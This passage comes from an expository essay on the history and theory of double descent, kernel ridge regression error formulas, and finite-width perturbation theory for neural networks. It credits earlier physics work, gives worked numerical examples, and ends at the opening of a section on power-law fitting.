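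The same article credited four earlier papers with observing the transition in neural networks. One was a 1997 paper by Siegfried Bös and the physicist Manfred Opper. Another, Advani and Saxe's *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), used exact calculations for linear networks to show that overfitting is worst when the number of effective parameters equals the number of examples. Making a network near that point either smaller or larger could therefore improve it.

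A third paper, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018), showed the full curve for deep networks two months before the December 2018 preprint by Belkin and colleagues. The group, made up largely of physicists, compared the peak to jamming, the point at which loose grains lock into a rigid pile. As they added parameters, the error fell, rose to a sharp cusp at the transition, and then slowly declined toward a limit. Stopping the training early removed the cusp. Belkin and colleagues therefore added only the range of models, the explanation in terms of small weights, and the name.

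### The letter to PNAS

In April 2020, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published the article, accepted a letter of protest titled *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In it, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) wrote that double descent "has not been overlooked historically". Most of their examples concern minimum-norm linear regression, which uses ordinary least squares when there are fewer parameters than examples and otherwise takes the exact fit with the smallest weights. Physicists knew it as the pseudo-inverse solution.

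- In 1989 F. Vallet and two co-authors trained such classifiers on artificial data and found double descent experimentally. They also showed that some regularization helps.
- In 1990 Opper and three co-authors gave the first theory. For very large networks, they showed that the student improves as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1, in either direction.
- In 2000 Robert Duin, who worked on pattern recognition, plotted error against the number of features on real data. Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare his curves with those of 2019, and call them quite similar.

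The letter also cites a 1998 experiment by Marina Skurichina and Duin that comes close to the practical lesson of 2019. They improved a classifier at the peak of the error curve by adding purely random features.

Vallet and Opper, though, plotted a learning curve, in which the model stays the same and the number of examples grows. Duin and Belkin plotted a feature curve, in which the data stay the same and the model grows. Loog and colleagues argue that only the ratio of the number of examples to the size of the model matters, so both curves cross the same peak.

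This is right for the peak. For a linear student with 100 parameters, a target of variance 1 and label noise of variance 0.04, the error above the noise in the high-dimensional limit is 0.54 with 50 examples, 0.36 with 80 and 0.81 with 95. It is infinite at 100 and falls to 0.04 at 200. This learning curve has two descents, but the second is unsurprising because people expect more data to help. The only odd part is the rise in error between 80 and 100 examples. On a feature curve, the second descent contradicts the textbook, because the data stay the same and the model has far more parameters than it needs. A physicist in 1990 could therefore see the peak and both descents on a learning curve and still have no reason to recommend bigger models.

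Loog and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the 2019 findings go "significantly" beyond minimum-norm regression because they include two-layer networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They also point out that some methods may have no peak. The support vector machine, a classifier that keeps the widest possible margin between two classes, improved steadily in Duin's experiments. The writers had some stake in the history, as most of them worked at Delft, where Duin did his research, and two of the letter's ten references are to their own papers.

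Belkin's one-page answer appeared in May 2020 as *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), with the subtitle "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". The subtitle suggests the defense that the peak is old and the interesting part lies past it. Two of the four 2019 authors soon gave fuller credit elsewhere. In the October 2020 version of a follow-up paper, *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and Xu wrote that the curve's shape appears throughout the literature, and cited Vallet, Opper and the letter. After that, the two sides had little left to dispute about who saw the peak first.

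The old vocabulary may have made the early papers harder to find. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) explains that "peaking" has two meanings. On a learning curve, it is the spike in error where the number of training examples equals the number of parameters. On a feature curve, it traditionally meant the ordinary U-shaped error curve, in which performance peaks and then worsens as features are added. Someone searching for "peaking" to find work on the second descent would mostly have found papers about the U-shaped curve.

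### The view from numerical analysis

Numerical analysts, who study how computers approximate functions, also had both halves of the curve. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) samples tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100. The maximum error shrinks as the degree rises to about 20, then grows to more than ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial passes through every point and swings wildly between them. The error falls again from degree 50 to 58.

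Trefethen dates the first half to 1901, when the swings of high-degree polynomials became known as the Runge phenomenon. The second half needed a rule for choosing among the infinitely many polynomials that pass through all the points, which he dates to the matrix software of the 1970s. He asks whether anyone put the two halves together before 2019. Perhaps nobody had for polynomials, but the letter of 2020 had shown that someone had for random data.

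In his example, the second descent removes the high-degree polynomials' enormous errors, but they never fit the function closely, and he says they can't compete with methods designed for the purpose. The fit improves if the student is penalized more for using high degrees. Whether a large model beats a small one therefore depends on which solutions the student's fitting method favors, and the ridge regression formula gives that dependence exactly.

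### The general formula

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. A kernel is the function that scores how similar two inputs are. Any kernel splits the functions a student can learn into basic patterns, here called directions, and gives each an eigenvalue that measures how easily the student picks it up. The student chooses the function that minimizes

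(sum of squared training errors) + δ · Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ,

where cᵢ is the amount of direction i in the function and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. A direction with a small eigenvalue is expensive to use. In ordinary linear regression the directions are uncorrelated combinations of the input features.

The typical test error takes three steps. First solve

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

for κ. Then set

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

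The error is

n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) · [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²].

The symbols mean the following.

- n is the number of training examples.
- δ is the ridge, the strength of the penalty. At δ = 0 the student fits the data exactly if it can, and takes the cheapest exact fit.
- κ works as a cutoff. The student learns directions with eigenvalues far above κ and mostly ignores those far below it.
- Lᵢ is the learnability of direction i, a number between 0 and 1. On average the student recovers this share of the target in that direction.
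- vᵢ is the amount of direction i in the true target, scaled so that Σ vᵢ² is the target's mean square.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The test error is a mean squared error on new, equally noisy labels, so it includes σ².

The square bracket contains what the student misses plus the noise it can't predict. The factor in front comes from overfitting, and a rough argument explains its form. When the student fits its examples, whatever it would otherwise get wrong acts like noise whose variance is the test error, E. Fitting that noise along direction i adds E · Lᵢ²/n to the test error. So E equals the bracket plus E · Σ Lᵢ²/n, and solving for E gives the formula.

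For a worked example, take 10 directions with eigenvalue 1, another 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, 100 examples and no ridge. The first equation becomes

100 = 10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ),

which gives κ ≈ 0.0101. Each strong direction then has L ≈ 0.99 and each weak one L ≈ 0.09. The squares sum to about 17.9, so the prefactor is 100/82.1, or about 1.22.

Suppose the target has mean square 1 and the labels have no noise. If the target lies entirely in the strong directions, the test error is about 0.0001. If it lies in the weak ones, the test error is 1.22 × 0.91² ≈ 1.01, slightly worse than always guessing zero. In both cases the student has 1,010 parameters and fits all 100 examples exactly, so counting parameters can't tell us which case applies.

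The prefactor falls and then rises again as data accumulate. It is about 2.17 with 11 examples, 1.22 with 100, 2.0 with 500 and infinite with 1,010. It has a mild peak when the student exhausts the strong directions and an infinite peak when the student exhausts them all. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan studied such repeated peaks in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (2021). In their models, the peaks come from fitting noisy labels and can vanish when the noise is removed. They contrast this with random-feature models, where the randomness of the features can cause the peak.

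*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (NeurIPS 2020), by three of Spigler's co-authors, examines the separate causes of two peaks in one learning curve. The conference chair reported that the reviewers unanimously liked the new distinction, and asked for some confusions to be cleared up.

### Equal eigenvalues

With p directions of equal eigenvalue, more directions than examples and no ridge, the algebra becomes easy. All the learnabilities are the same and must add up to n, so each is n/p. The squares add up to n²/p, and the prefactor is 1/(1 − n/p). Write r² for Σ vᵢ². Multiplying out and subtracting the unavoidable σ² leaves the excess error that statisticians report for p > n:

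r²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(p/n − 1).

With r² = σ² = 1, the excess error is about 10.1 at p/n = 1.1 and 1.5 at p/n = 2. As p/n grows further, it falls toward 1, the excess error of always guessing zero. The second descent therefore occurs, but when the noise is as strong as the signal, no exact fit does better than guessing zero. When p is smaller than n, every learnability is 1 and the excess error is σ²p/(n − p), which rises as p approaches n and forms the left side of the peak.

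Belkin, Hsu and Xu proved a version that holds for normally distributed inputs at any finite size. Their formula has σ²n/(p − n − 1) where the limiting formula has σ²n/(p − n). With 100 examples and 200 parameters, this difference raises the excess error only from 1.50 to 1.51. With 110 parameters it raises the error from 10.1 to 11.2, so the high-dimensional limit is least accurate near the peak.

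Their paper also covers a case closer to the feature curves of 2019. The target depends on 100 variables, and the student uses p of them, picked at random. The variables it doesn't use act as extra noise. In one example, with 40 training points and noise of variance 0.04, their formula gives a total error of 1.04 for a student that uses no variables, about 26 for one that uses 38, and 0.67 for one that uses all 100. The largest model does best, well past the peak. But if an expert picks the variables in order of usefulness, the best number to use is at most n, as in the textbooks. Belkin, Hsu and Xu regard the random case as typical of machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak, and the expert case as typical of science.

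In the equal-eigenvalue case, a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. At p/n = 1.1, with r² = σ² = 1, the best penalty cuts the excess error from 10.1 to 0.64. This supports part of the 2019 explanation for why the effect went unnoticed, since anyone who tuned the penalty carefully would have seen no peak. Physicists often studied the student model without a penalty over the whole range of n/p, so they saw the peak.

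The formula also explains the curves of 1989 and 1990, although their labels had no noise. Those students used linear regression to learn labels of +1 and −1, and a linear function can fit only part of the jump between them. For normally distributed inputs, the part it can't fit makes up 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the labels' variance and acts like noise. In the high-dimensional limit, the resulting classifier has an error rate of 34% with half as many examples as parameters, 50% with equal numbers and 21% with twice as many. The crude averaging student from the first section has an error rate of only 29% when examples and parameters are equal in number.

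### Who derived the formula, and how

The oldest version is by the statistical physicist Peter Sollich, who published it in 1999 for Gaussian process regression, the same method in Bayesian terms. His student made correct assumptions about the problem, so that vᵢ² is λᵢ on average and δ equals σ². A quick argument leads to his result. Each example measures direction i with an error made up of the label noise σ² and everything else the student has yet to learn, ε. After n examples the remaining uncertainty about direction i is therefore

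1/(1/λᵢ + n/(σ² + ε)).

With κ = (σ² + ε)/n, this equals κLᵢ. The uncertainties add up to ε, so ε = κ · Σ Lᵢ, and replacing ε with nκ − σ² gives the equation for κ. The last line of the general formula then simplifies to nκ.

Sollich did not prove that this approximation is accurate, and he and Anason Halees later showed that it can't always be. According to Viering and Loog, Sollich and Halees built problems with identical eigenvalues but different learning curves, so no formula that uses only eigenvalues can be right for both. The approximation still does well on many known cases. For instance, if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i² and there is no noise, it predicts an error proportional to 1/n, which agrees with an exact calculation. Dörthe Malzahn and Opper rederived the approximation by a different approach.

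Later versions removed Sollich's assumptions or replaced his argument.

- The statisticians Edgar Dobriban and Stefan Wager proved a formula for ridge regression with unequal eigenvalues, in a paper first posted in 2015. They used random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, and averaged over random targets.
- Trevor Hastie, Andrea Montanari, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani built on random matrix theory in 2019 to prove results for the student with no ridge. Belkin, Hsu and Xu say that these analyses need weaker assumptions about the data than their own, at the price of holding only in the limit.
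- Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the formula for arbitrary targets in 2020, once by extending Sollich's approach, which they credited, and once by the replica method. Both derivations are heuristic.
- Arthur Jacot and colleagues reached an equivalent result in the same year with random matrix theory. Theirs is a proof, provided that the features behave like normally distributed numbers.
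- James Simon and colleagues gave a simpler heuristic derivation, first posted in 2021, and presented it as a simplification of earlier work. The name "learnability" is theirs, as is the emphasis on the fact that the Lᵢ can never add up to more than n.
- Chen Cheng and Montanari proved in 2022 that the formula holds at finite n, with explicit limits on its error, even if the number of directions is infinite.
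- Atanasov and two co-authors rederived it in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) with tools from random matrix theory. Their paper is partly a review, written to make the tools accessible to physicists and machine learning researchers.

Only some of these count as independent discoveries. The best candidates are Sollich's approximation and Dobriban and Wager's theorem, which came from different fields and used different mathematics. The 2019 papers were at least simultaneous. Belkin, Hsu and Xu list three concurrent papers on the same student model, including Hastie's.

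The later work is more closely connected. Montanari worked on two of the proofs, and Pehlevan on both the 2020 derivation and the 2024 paper. Atanasov thanks Simon for discussions of random matrices at a physics meeting in Aspen, and all three authors thank Bordelon. By then, people from both traditions were reading each other's work and talking to each other, and a new derivation was usually a deliberate attempt to simplify or generalize an old one.

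### Did the rediscovery waste effort?

The argument that these repeated derivations wasted effort applies mainly to the years before 2019. Opper's result appeared in 1990, and the textbook that warned against zero training error came out in 2001. Hastie co-wrote that textbook, and in 2019 he was first author of one of the proofs that models that fit their training data exactly can still predict well. If statisticians had read the physics papers, some of them might have started on those proofs a decade or two sooner.

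Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, extends the complaint to learning theory. He argues that researchers could explain double descent with decades-old guarantees that depend on how far a trained model can be compressed rather than on how many parameters it has. His example is a degree-150 polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers, which is close to Trefethen's remedy. He thinks textbook authors should have taken account of what was already known, and that the communities need to be better connected. He explicitly declines to say who deserves priority.

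The later derivations added things the early ones lacked. Sollich didn't state when his formula could be trusted, and his own counterexamples showed that such a statement was needed. The later proofs supply it. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan removed the assumption that the student's beliefs match the target, which had kept the formula from describing the worked example above. The effort spent treating the peak as a new mystery seems mostly wasted. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* sensibly credits physicists of the 1990s with seeing double descent first, and the work that began with Belkin with recognizing why it matters to modern machine learning.

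### One curve or two?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar question whether the second descent contradicts the textbook account. They argue that the published plots for older methods put two kinds of complexity on one axis.

The clearest example is the 2019 random forest experiment by Belkin and colleagues. They first let a tree grow more leaves until it fitted the data exactly, then kept the trees at full size and averaged more of them. Both steps add parameters, but averaging makes the prediction smoother. Curth and her co-authors found that the second descent begins exactly where the plot switches from adding leaves to adding trees. By switching at other points, they could move the peak away from where the model first fits its data exactly.

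In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Up to p = n, each new feature gives the student another direction in which to fit. Beyond that, the student still has only n directions, and extra features only improve those. Curth and her co-authors therefore count effective parameters by measuring how strongly predictions on unseen inputs depend on the individual training labels. When they plot test error against that number, the double descents they examined become ordinary curves with a single bend.

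In the ridge formula, Σ Lᵢ² is a comparable count. With equal eigenvalues and no ridge, it equals p when the number of parameters p is below n and n²/p when p is above n, so it rises to n at the peak and then falls. By this measure, a model with 2n parameters is as simple as one with n/2, since both have a count of n/2, and in both the noise contributes 2σ² to the test error.

This account keeps the old U-shaped curve but stops measuring complexity by the number of parameters. It is also more consistent with the 2019 explanation than the 2023 paper's title suggests, because Belkin and colleagues had already said that larger models yield simpler functions. The reanalysis covers linear regression, trees and boosting (which adds small models one after another), so it does not settle what causes the cusp that Spigler and colleagues measured in deep networks.

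## Perturbation theory for wide neural networks

The ridge regression formula assumes a fixed kernel, but the way a real neural network compares inputs changes as it trains. However, a network in the usual setup trains exactly like kernel regression if every layer has infinite width, meaning infinitely many units. When a system is close to a solvable one, physicists use perturbation theory, which starts from the solvable version and adds corrections in powers of a small number. For neural networks, that number is 1/width or, as it turned out, depth divided by width.

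### Why infinite width is simple

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number x as its input. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ Vᵢ σ(Uᵢx),

where Uᵢ and Vᵢ are the weights into and out of unit i, and σ is the activation function, a fixed curve that every unit applies to its total. Before training, the program draws each weight at random from a normal distribution. The output is then a sum of n independent terms, each of size about 1/√n, so by the central limit theorem it becomes normally distributed (Gaussian) as n grows. The outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian too. Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, trace interest in this limit to Radford Neal's work of 1996.

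In a deeper network, the same argument applies layer by layer. If we hold one layer's outputs fixed, the input to each unit in the next layer is exactly Gaussian, because it is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers. Its variance is an average over the units of the previous layer, which stops fluctuating when there are infinitely many units.

Physicists call a field "free" if its particles pass through one another without interacting. A free field is Gaussian, so the averages of f(x₁)f(x₂) for every pair of inputs determine every other average. At finite width, each layer would be a free theory if the layer before it were fixed, but the previous layer still fluctuates. The physicist Zhang, in lecture slides on field theories of deep networks, builds the whole 1/n expansion from the corrections these fluctuations cause. They make each unit's distribution a mixture of Gaussians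 with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. All the units in a layer share the same fluctuating variance, so they are no longer independent, and physicists describe them as interacting.

Training is equally simple at infinite width. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output at input x. It is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the two outputs' derivatives with respect to that parameter. At finite width the NTK is random and drifts during training, but at infinite width it is deterministic and constant. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe this as the lazy regime, in which the network's internal representations are essentially frozen. That makes the theory solvable but rules out learning useful features from the data, which most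 people think deep networks are good at.

### Counting powers of the width

In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019), Dyer and Gur-Ari proposed a quick way to tell how fast any such correction shrinks as the network widens. Both worked at Google and had come from physics. They adapted Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organize averages over Gaussian variables. The diagrams rest on Isserlis' theorem, which says that the average of a product of Gaussian variables is the sum, over all the ways to pair them up, of the product of the pairs' averages.

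The simplest interesting example uses an activation function that returns its input unchanged and a network input of 1, so that f = (1/√n) · Σ VᵢUᵢ. The average of f⁴ can be computed from diagrams with four dots, one for each copy of f. In each diagram, V lines join the dots in pairs, and U lines also join them in pairs. Every dot has one line of each kind, so the lines form closed loops. Each dot contributes a factor of 1/√n, and each loop contributes a factor of n because one index still runs over all n units.

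- There are three ways to pair the V's and three ways to pair the U's, which makes nine diagrams.
- In three of them the two pairings agree. The dots form two separate loops, and each diagram contributes (1/√n)⁴ · n² = 1.
- In the other six, a single loop runs through all four dots, and each contributes (1/√n)⁴ · n = 1/n.

The average is therefore 3 + 6/n. A Gaussian of variance 1 would give 3, and the interaction adds 6/n. For a thousand units, the average is 3.006.

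With more layers, a weight between two hidden layers has two indices that run over n units, one for the unit it leaves and one for the unit it enters. Dyer and Gur-Ari draw this weight as a double line, a device they took from Gerard 't Hooft's work in theoretical physics. The weights at the two ends of the network have only one such index, so their lines stay single. Dyer and Gur-Ari also needed a rule for derivatives with respect to the weights, and they knew of no physicist who had used one. Under this rule, if two factors share a derivative, the diagram must contain a line between them.

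Their central conjecture removes the need to draw anything. It concerns correlation functions, which are averages, over the random initial weights, of products of the output and its derivatives. Suppose the product has m factors. Connect any two that share a derivative, and count the connected clusters with an even number of factors, nₑ, and with an odd number, nₒ. The conjecture is that the correlation function grows no faster than nˢ, where

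s = nₑ + nₒ/2 − m/2.

One example is the speed at which the NTK changes during training. Its formula contains four factors: a second derivative of the output, two first derivatives and the output itself. The three derivatives form one cluster and the output forms another. So nₑ = 0, nₒ = 2 and s = 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and the kernel changes at a rate of at most order 1/n. The best previous bound was of order 1/√n. For a width of 1,000, the new bound is roughly 0.1% and the old one 3%, ignoring constant factors, which the conjecture does not specify.

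### What they proved and what they measured

Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for networks of any depth with a linear activation function, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. For ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, their proof covers any depth but requires all the inputs in the product to be the same.

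For everything else they relied on simulation. They took networks with three hidden layers and widths n from 128 to 8,192, averaged over 1,000 random initializations at each width, and fitted the exponent. For a close relative of the kernel's rate of change, where the conjecture gives −1, they measured −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. In one of the six test cases, the conjecture again gave −1, but they measured −2.01 for the linear and ReLU networks. This result is consistent with the conjecture, which gives only an upper bound, but it shows that the bound can be too high by a factor of n.

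To get from the kernel's rate of change to its total change, they also assumed, without proof, that the kernel is a well-behaved function of training time and that they could exchange its power series in time with the limit of large width. Replica calculations swap limits in a similar way, but here readers were told that the result was unproved, in a paragraph on limitations in the introduction that begins, "The main result of this paper is a conjecture."

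The lack of a complete proof apparently did not hurt Dyer and Gur-Ari's paper much with machine learning reviewers. Gur-Ari gave a talk on an earlier version at a 2019 workshop called "Theoretical Physics for Deep Learning", where one would expect a friendly audience. ICLR, which has a much broader audience, then accepted the paper for its 2020 meeting as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a minority of accepted papers. I would not read too much into one decision, since the paper had partial proofs, extensive simulations and a better bound on a quantity theorists already cared about. Still, reviewers who insisted on theorems would have had an easy reason to reject it.

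NeurIPS's published reviews of a related 2019 paper, which treats very wide networks as linear models, give some idea of what such reviewers wanted. One reviewer complained about barely visible dashed lines in a figure and was satisfied with the reply. The authors also had to answer for not discussing "lazy training", which Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach had analyzed at about the same time. They called the omission an oversight and promised to correct it. They also conceded that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime, which raises a question of relevance that is much harder to resolve than missing credit.

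Aitken and Gur-Ari soon extended the proof to networks of any depth whose activation function is a polynomial. For functions such as tanh, which have a power series, the theorem covers the series cut off at any finite order but not the function itself. It does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so has no such series. One of their worked examples shows how much the missing constants can matter. If the activation function squares its input, the average of f⁴ is proportional to 9 + 96/n. At a width of 1,000 the correction is 1.1%, over five times the 0.2% of the linear network above, although both shrink as 1/n.

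### The same equations from two mathematicians

Jiaoyang Huang (not the Huang of the perceptron bound) and Yau approached the problem as mathematicians in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019). They wanted to explain why convolutional networks, a type designed for images, had beaten their own infinite-width kernels by 5% to 6% in earlier experiments. They thought the likely cause was that the kernel of a finite network changes during training.

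The network's output changes at a rate set by the NTK. The NTK changes at a rate set by a more complicated kernel that compares three inputs, which changes at a rate set by one that compares four, and so on indefinitely. Huang and Yau called this sequence of equations the neural tangent hierarchy. Dyer and Gur-Ari had written down essentially the same equations, and noted in their paper that Huang and Yau's had come out while they were finishing their own and overlapped with it significantly. Both papers date from September 2019, and the simultaneous discovery caused little trouble.

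Dyer and Gur-Ari used their conjecture to argue that the fifth and higher equations in the hierarchy contribute only at order 1/n², where n is the network's width. They dropped those equations and solved the rest to get explicit formulas for the first finite-width correction, which they compared with small networks trained to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits. Huang and Yau proved that truncating the hierarchy is valid and that keeping enough equations makes the error as small as desired.

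They also proved that the kernel changes at a rate of order 1/width, up to logarithmic factors. This confirms the physicists' exponent, and in one respect strengthens it, because the result holds for nearly every random initialization and not only on average. The price is a list of conditions:

- The activation function must be smooth with bounded derivatives, which admits tanh and excludes ReLU.
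- Any small handful of training inputs must be linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others.
- Training must proceed in infinitely small steps on the whole dataset. Real training takes finite steps on random batches, a case Dyer and Gur-Ari treated with their conjecture.
- The training time can't be much longer than the square root of the width.
- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.

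Huang and Yau also improved an existing guarantee that training reaches zero error. The old guarantee required a width of about the fourth power of the number of examples, and theirs requires the third power. For a thousand examples, ignoring constants, that is still a billion units per layer. The theorem is valid, but it covers networks nobody builds, and it has the same weakness as the worst-case bounds in the first section.

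### Depth divided by width

The last condition on the list hides the most important physical effect, which is that the coefficient of the order-1/n correction grows with depth. A short calculation for ReLU networks shows this.

Let G be the variance of the totals arriving at one layer, given the layer before it. With the standard scaling of the initial weights, the next layer's variance equals G on average, whatever the width, but the average of its square is (1 + 5/n)G². After L hidden layers, the average of f⁴ is therefore exactly (1 + 5/n)ᴸ times its Gaussian value. First-order perturbation theory approximates this factor as 1 + 5L/n.

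| Hidden layers | Width | Depth/width | Exact factor | First-order factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.051 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 131 | 6 |

The second and third rows nearly agree because the two networks have the same ratio of depth to width, even though one is ten times as wide as the other. The expansion is useless in the fourth row.

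For the network with ten layers of 1,000 units, the depth-to-width ratio of 0.01 controls corrections to averages over random initializations, so first-order theory looks excellent for those averages. Fluctuations between initializations are larger because their typical size scales as the square root of the ratio. The variance G differs by about 23% from one initialization to the next, and someone who trains a single network gets one of these values rather than the average.

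The mathematicians Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved the corresponding result for the NTK in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020). For ReLU networks at random initialization, they found that the kernel's standard deviation and the average size of its first change in training are both exponential in the ratio of depth to width. They measure this ratio precisely by adding up 1/width over all the layers, which again gives 0.01 for ten layers of 1,000. The kernel is therefore fixed in networks that are much wider than they are deep, but a network whose depth grows along with its width can have infinitely many parameters and still have a random, changing kernel.

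This theorem limits what we can conclude from Dyer and Gur-Ari's exponents, which apply at fixed depth. It does not cover training beyond the first step. Hanin later proved estimates in powers of 1/width for random networks with a much larger class of activation functions, and the ratio of depth to width again set the size of the fluctuations.

### A physics textbook for deep learning

Physicists using the replica method had the answer decades before the proof, but for wide networks a theorem about the key ratio came before the fullest physics treatment. That treatment, Roberts and Yaida's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), is a book that grew out of a research project with Hanin, whom they credit on the cover. Cambridge University Press published it in 2022.

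Roberts and Yaida aim to build an effective theory, an approximate description that keeps the few quantities that matter at a chosen scale. They compare this to the work of the physicists who explained the steam engine's thermodynamics by the statistics of molecules. They track how the distribution of signals changes from one layer to the next, including how far it departs from a Gaussian. They liken this to renormalization, the procedure physicists use to follow how a description changes with scale.

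A network's behavior depends on the ratio of its depth to its width. If the ratio is close to zero, the network behaves as if it were infinitely wide and learns no new representations. If it is near one or above, fluctuations between initializations overwhelm the signal and the expansion fails. Roberts and Yaida argue that useful networks lie in between, at a small but nonzero ratio, and use information theory to estimate the best value. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units is well inside the range where they expect the first correction to suffice.

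They write in the preface that they place "intuition above formality", but add that this does not mean sloppy calculations, since they print every step. They left out the numerical checks. They report having tested all the formulas thoroughly on their own computers, but see little to learn from a plot of two curves lying on top of each other. Readers can run the checks themselves, and the book has a website for errors.

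Roberts and Yaida leave out the matching simulations that a physics paper would normally show, which is unusual even by physicists' standards. They ask readers to trust the match or reproduce it. That is reasonable for a formula about random initial weights, which readers can check with a few lines of code, but it asks more of them for formulas about fully trained networks, where the outcome depends on many choices. Roberts and Yaida are also relaxed about credit. They describe the book as a break with the historical line of development and say that their references favor recent influential results over completeness.

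They also criticize theorists who prefer proofs, arguing that much theoretical work rests on assumptions too unrealistic for its conclusions to apply to networks as people use them. Huang and Yau's billion-unit layers make that complaint easy to understand. But most of the book concerns multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Roberts and Yaida chose them for teaching and expect many results to carry over to other architectures, though this has to be checked for each one. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dyer, 2020) had already extended the counting rules to convolutional networks and to networks with connections that skip layers.

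### Is finite width where features come from?

One objection to the whole program concerns its starting point. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls the infinite-width kernel theory beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn", because it has no feature learning. Roberts and Yaida largely agree. They regard the infinite-width limit as equivalent to a network without hidden layers and use it only as a starting point. The objection therefore applies to their book only if their corrections to the limit are too small or of the wrong kind.

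They may be of the wrong kind because of the factor of 1/√n in front of the output. To change the output by 1, each of the n units needs to change its contribution by only 1/√n of its typical size. That is about 3% for n = 1,000 and zero for infinite n, so the features of an infinitely wide network stay fixed. If the output is divided by n instead, each unit has to change by an amount comparable to its own size, however many units there are. An infinitely wide network can then learn features without any correction for finite width. According to Lavie and colleagues, whether an infinitely wide network is lazy or learns features depends on how its initial scale and learning rate vary with its width.

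Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that the frontier has moved from networks at initialization and the lazy regime to the dynamics of feature learning. The main tool is dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of all the other units on one unit with an average that evolves during training, and solves for the unit and the average together. Like the 1/width expansion, it is a physicists' method, so if it displaces that expansion as the standard account of feature learning, the change will be from one physics approach to another and will have little to do with proofs.

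Researchers still use the expansion for the narrower purpose of correcting the wide-network limit, and Huang and Deng count finite-width effects among the key open problems. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, which Guillen, Misof and Gerken presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduces diagrams that simplify the layer-by-layer algebra. They compute the quantities that determine the first correction to training, using Roberts and Yaida's names for them. They also prove that for ReLU networks the average NTK of an input with itself has no finite-width correction. Similarly, the average of G in the calculation above stays constant from layer to layer at any width, though the fluctuations of G grow with depth.

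## Heavy-tailed weight matrices and the fitting of power laws

The expansion in powers of 1/width starts from random weights, but another line of research with roots in physics looks for regularities in the weights of trained networks. Researchers report finding a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Scientists who study networks of links, such as citations between papers, had already argued about power laws for years, and several of their objections also apply to neural networks.

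### Preferential attachment and its precursors

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert tried to explain why a few web pages have an enormous number of links while most have hardly any. In *Emergence of scaling in random networks*, they grew artificial networks by adding nodes one at a time and linking each new node to m existing nodes, favoring each in proportion to the links it already had. They called this bias preferential attachment.

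Under these rules, the network has about mt links after t arrivals, and so 2mt link ends. A node with k links therefore gains more at a rate of m · k/(2mt) = k/(2t), and a node that arrived at time s has about m√(t/s) links by time t. Only nodes that arrived before time tm²/k² have more than k links, and they make up a fraction m²/k² of the total. With m = 2, about 1% of nodes have more than 20 links and 0.01% have more than 200. The share with exactly k links falls as 1/k³, and physicists call a network with such a power law scale-free.

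Barabási and Albert also tested the model without each rule. When nodes arrived but formed links at random, the distribution fell exponentially and large hubs disappeared. They concluded that a stable power law needs both growth and preferential attachment. The real networks they studied had exponents between 2.1 and 4, so the model explained the shape of the distribution better than its steepness.

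The mechanism was much older. The statistician Udny Yule used a version of it in 1925 to explain why a few genera contain most of the species, and Herbert Simon generalized it in 1955 to word frequencies, city sizes and incomes. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, traces the network version to Derek de Solla Price, who called it cumulative advantage in his 1976 model of citations. Price's model is the closest to the 1999 paper's, since it also grows a network node by node. The 1999 paper is a near-rediscovery by the first section's test, which is whether two results cover the same model under the same assumptions. It added the experiments with one rule removed, and it persuaded physicists that one explanation might cover the web, power grids and film casts.

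### Why a straight line is weak evidence

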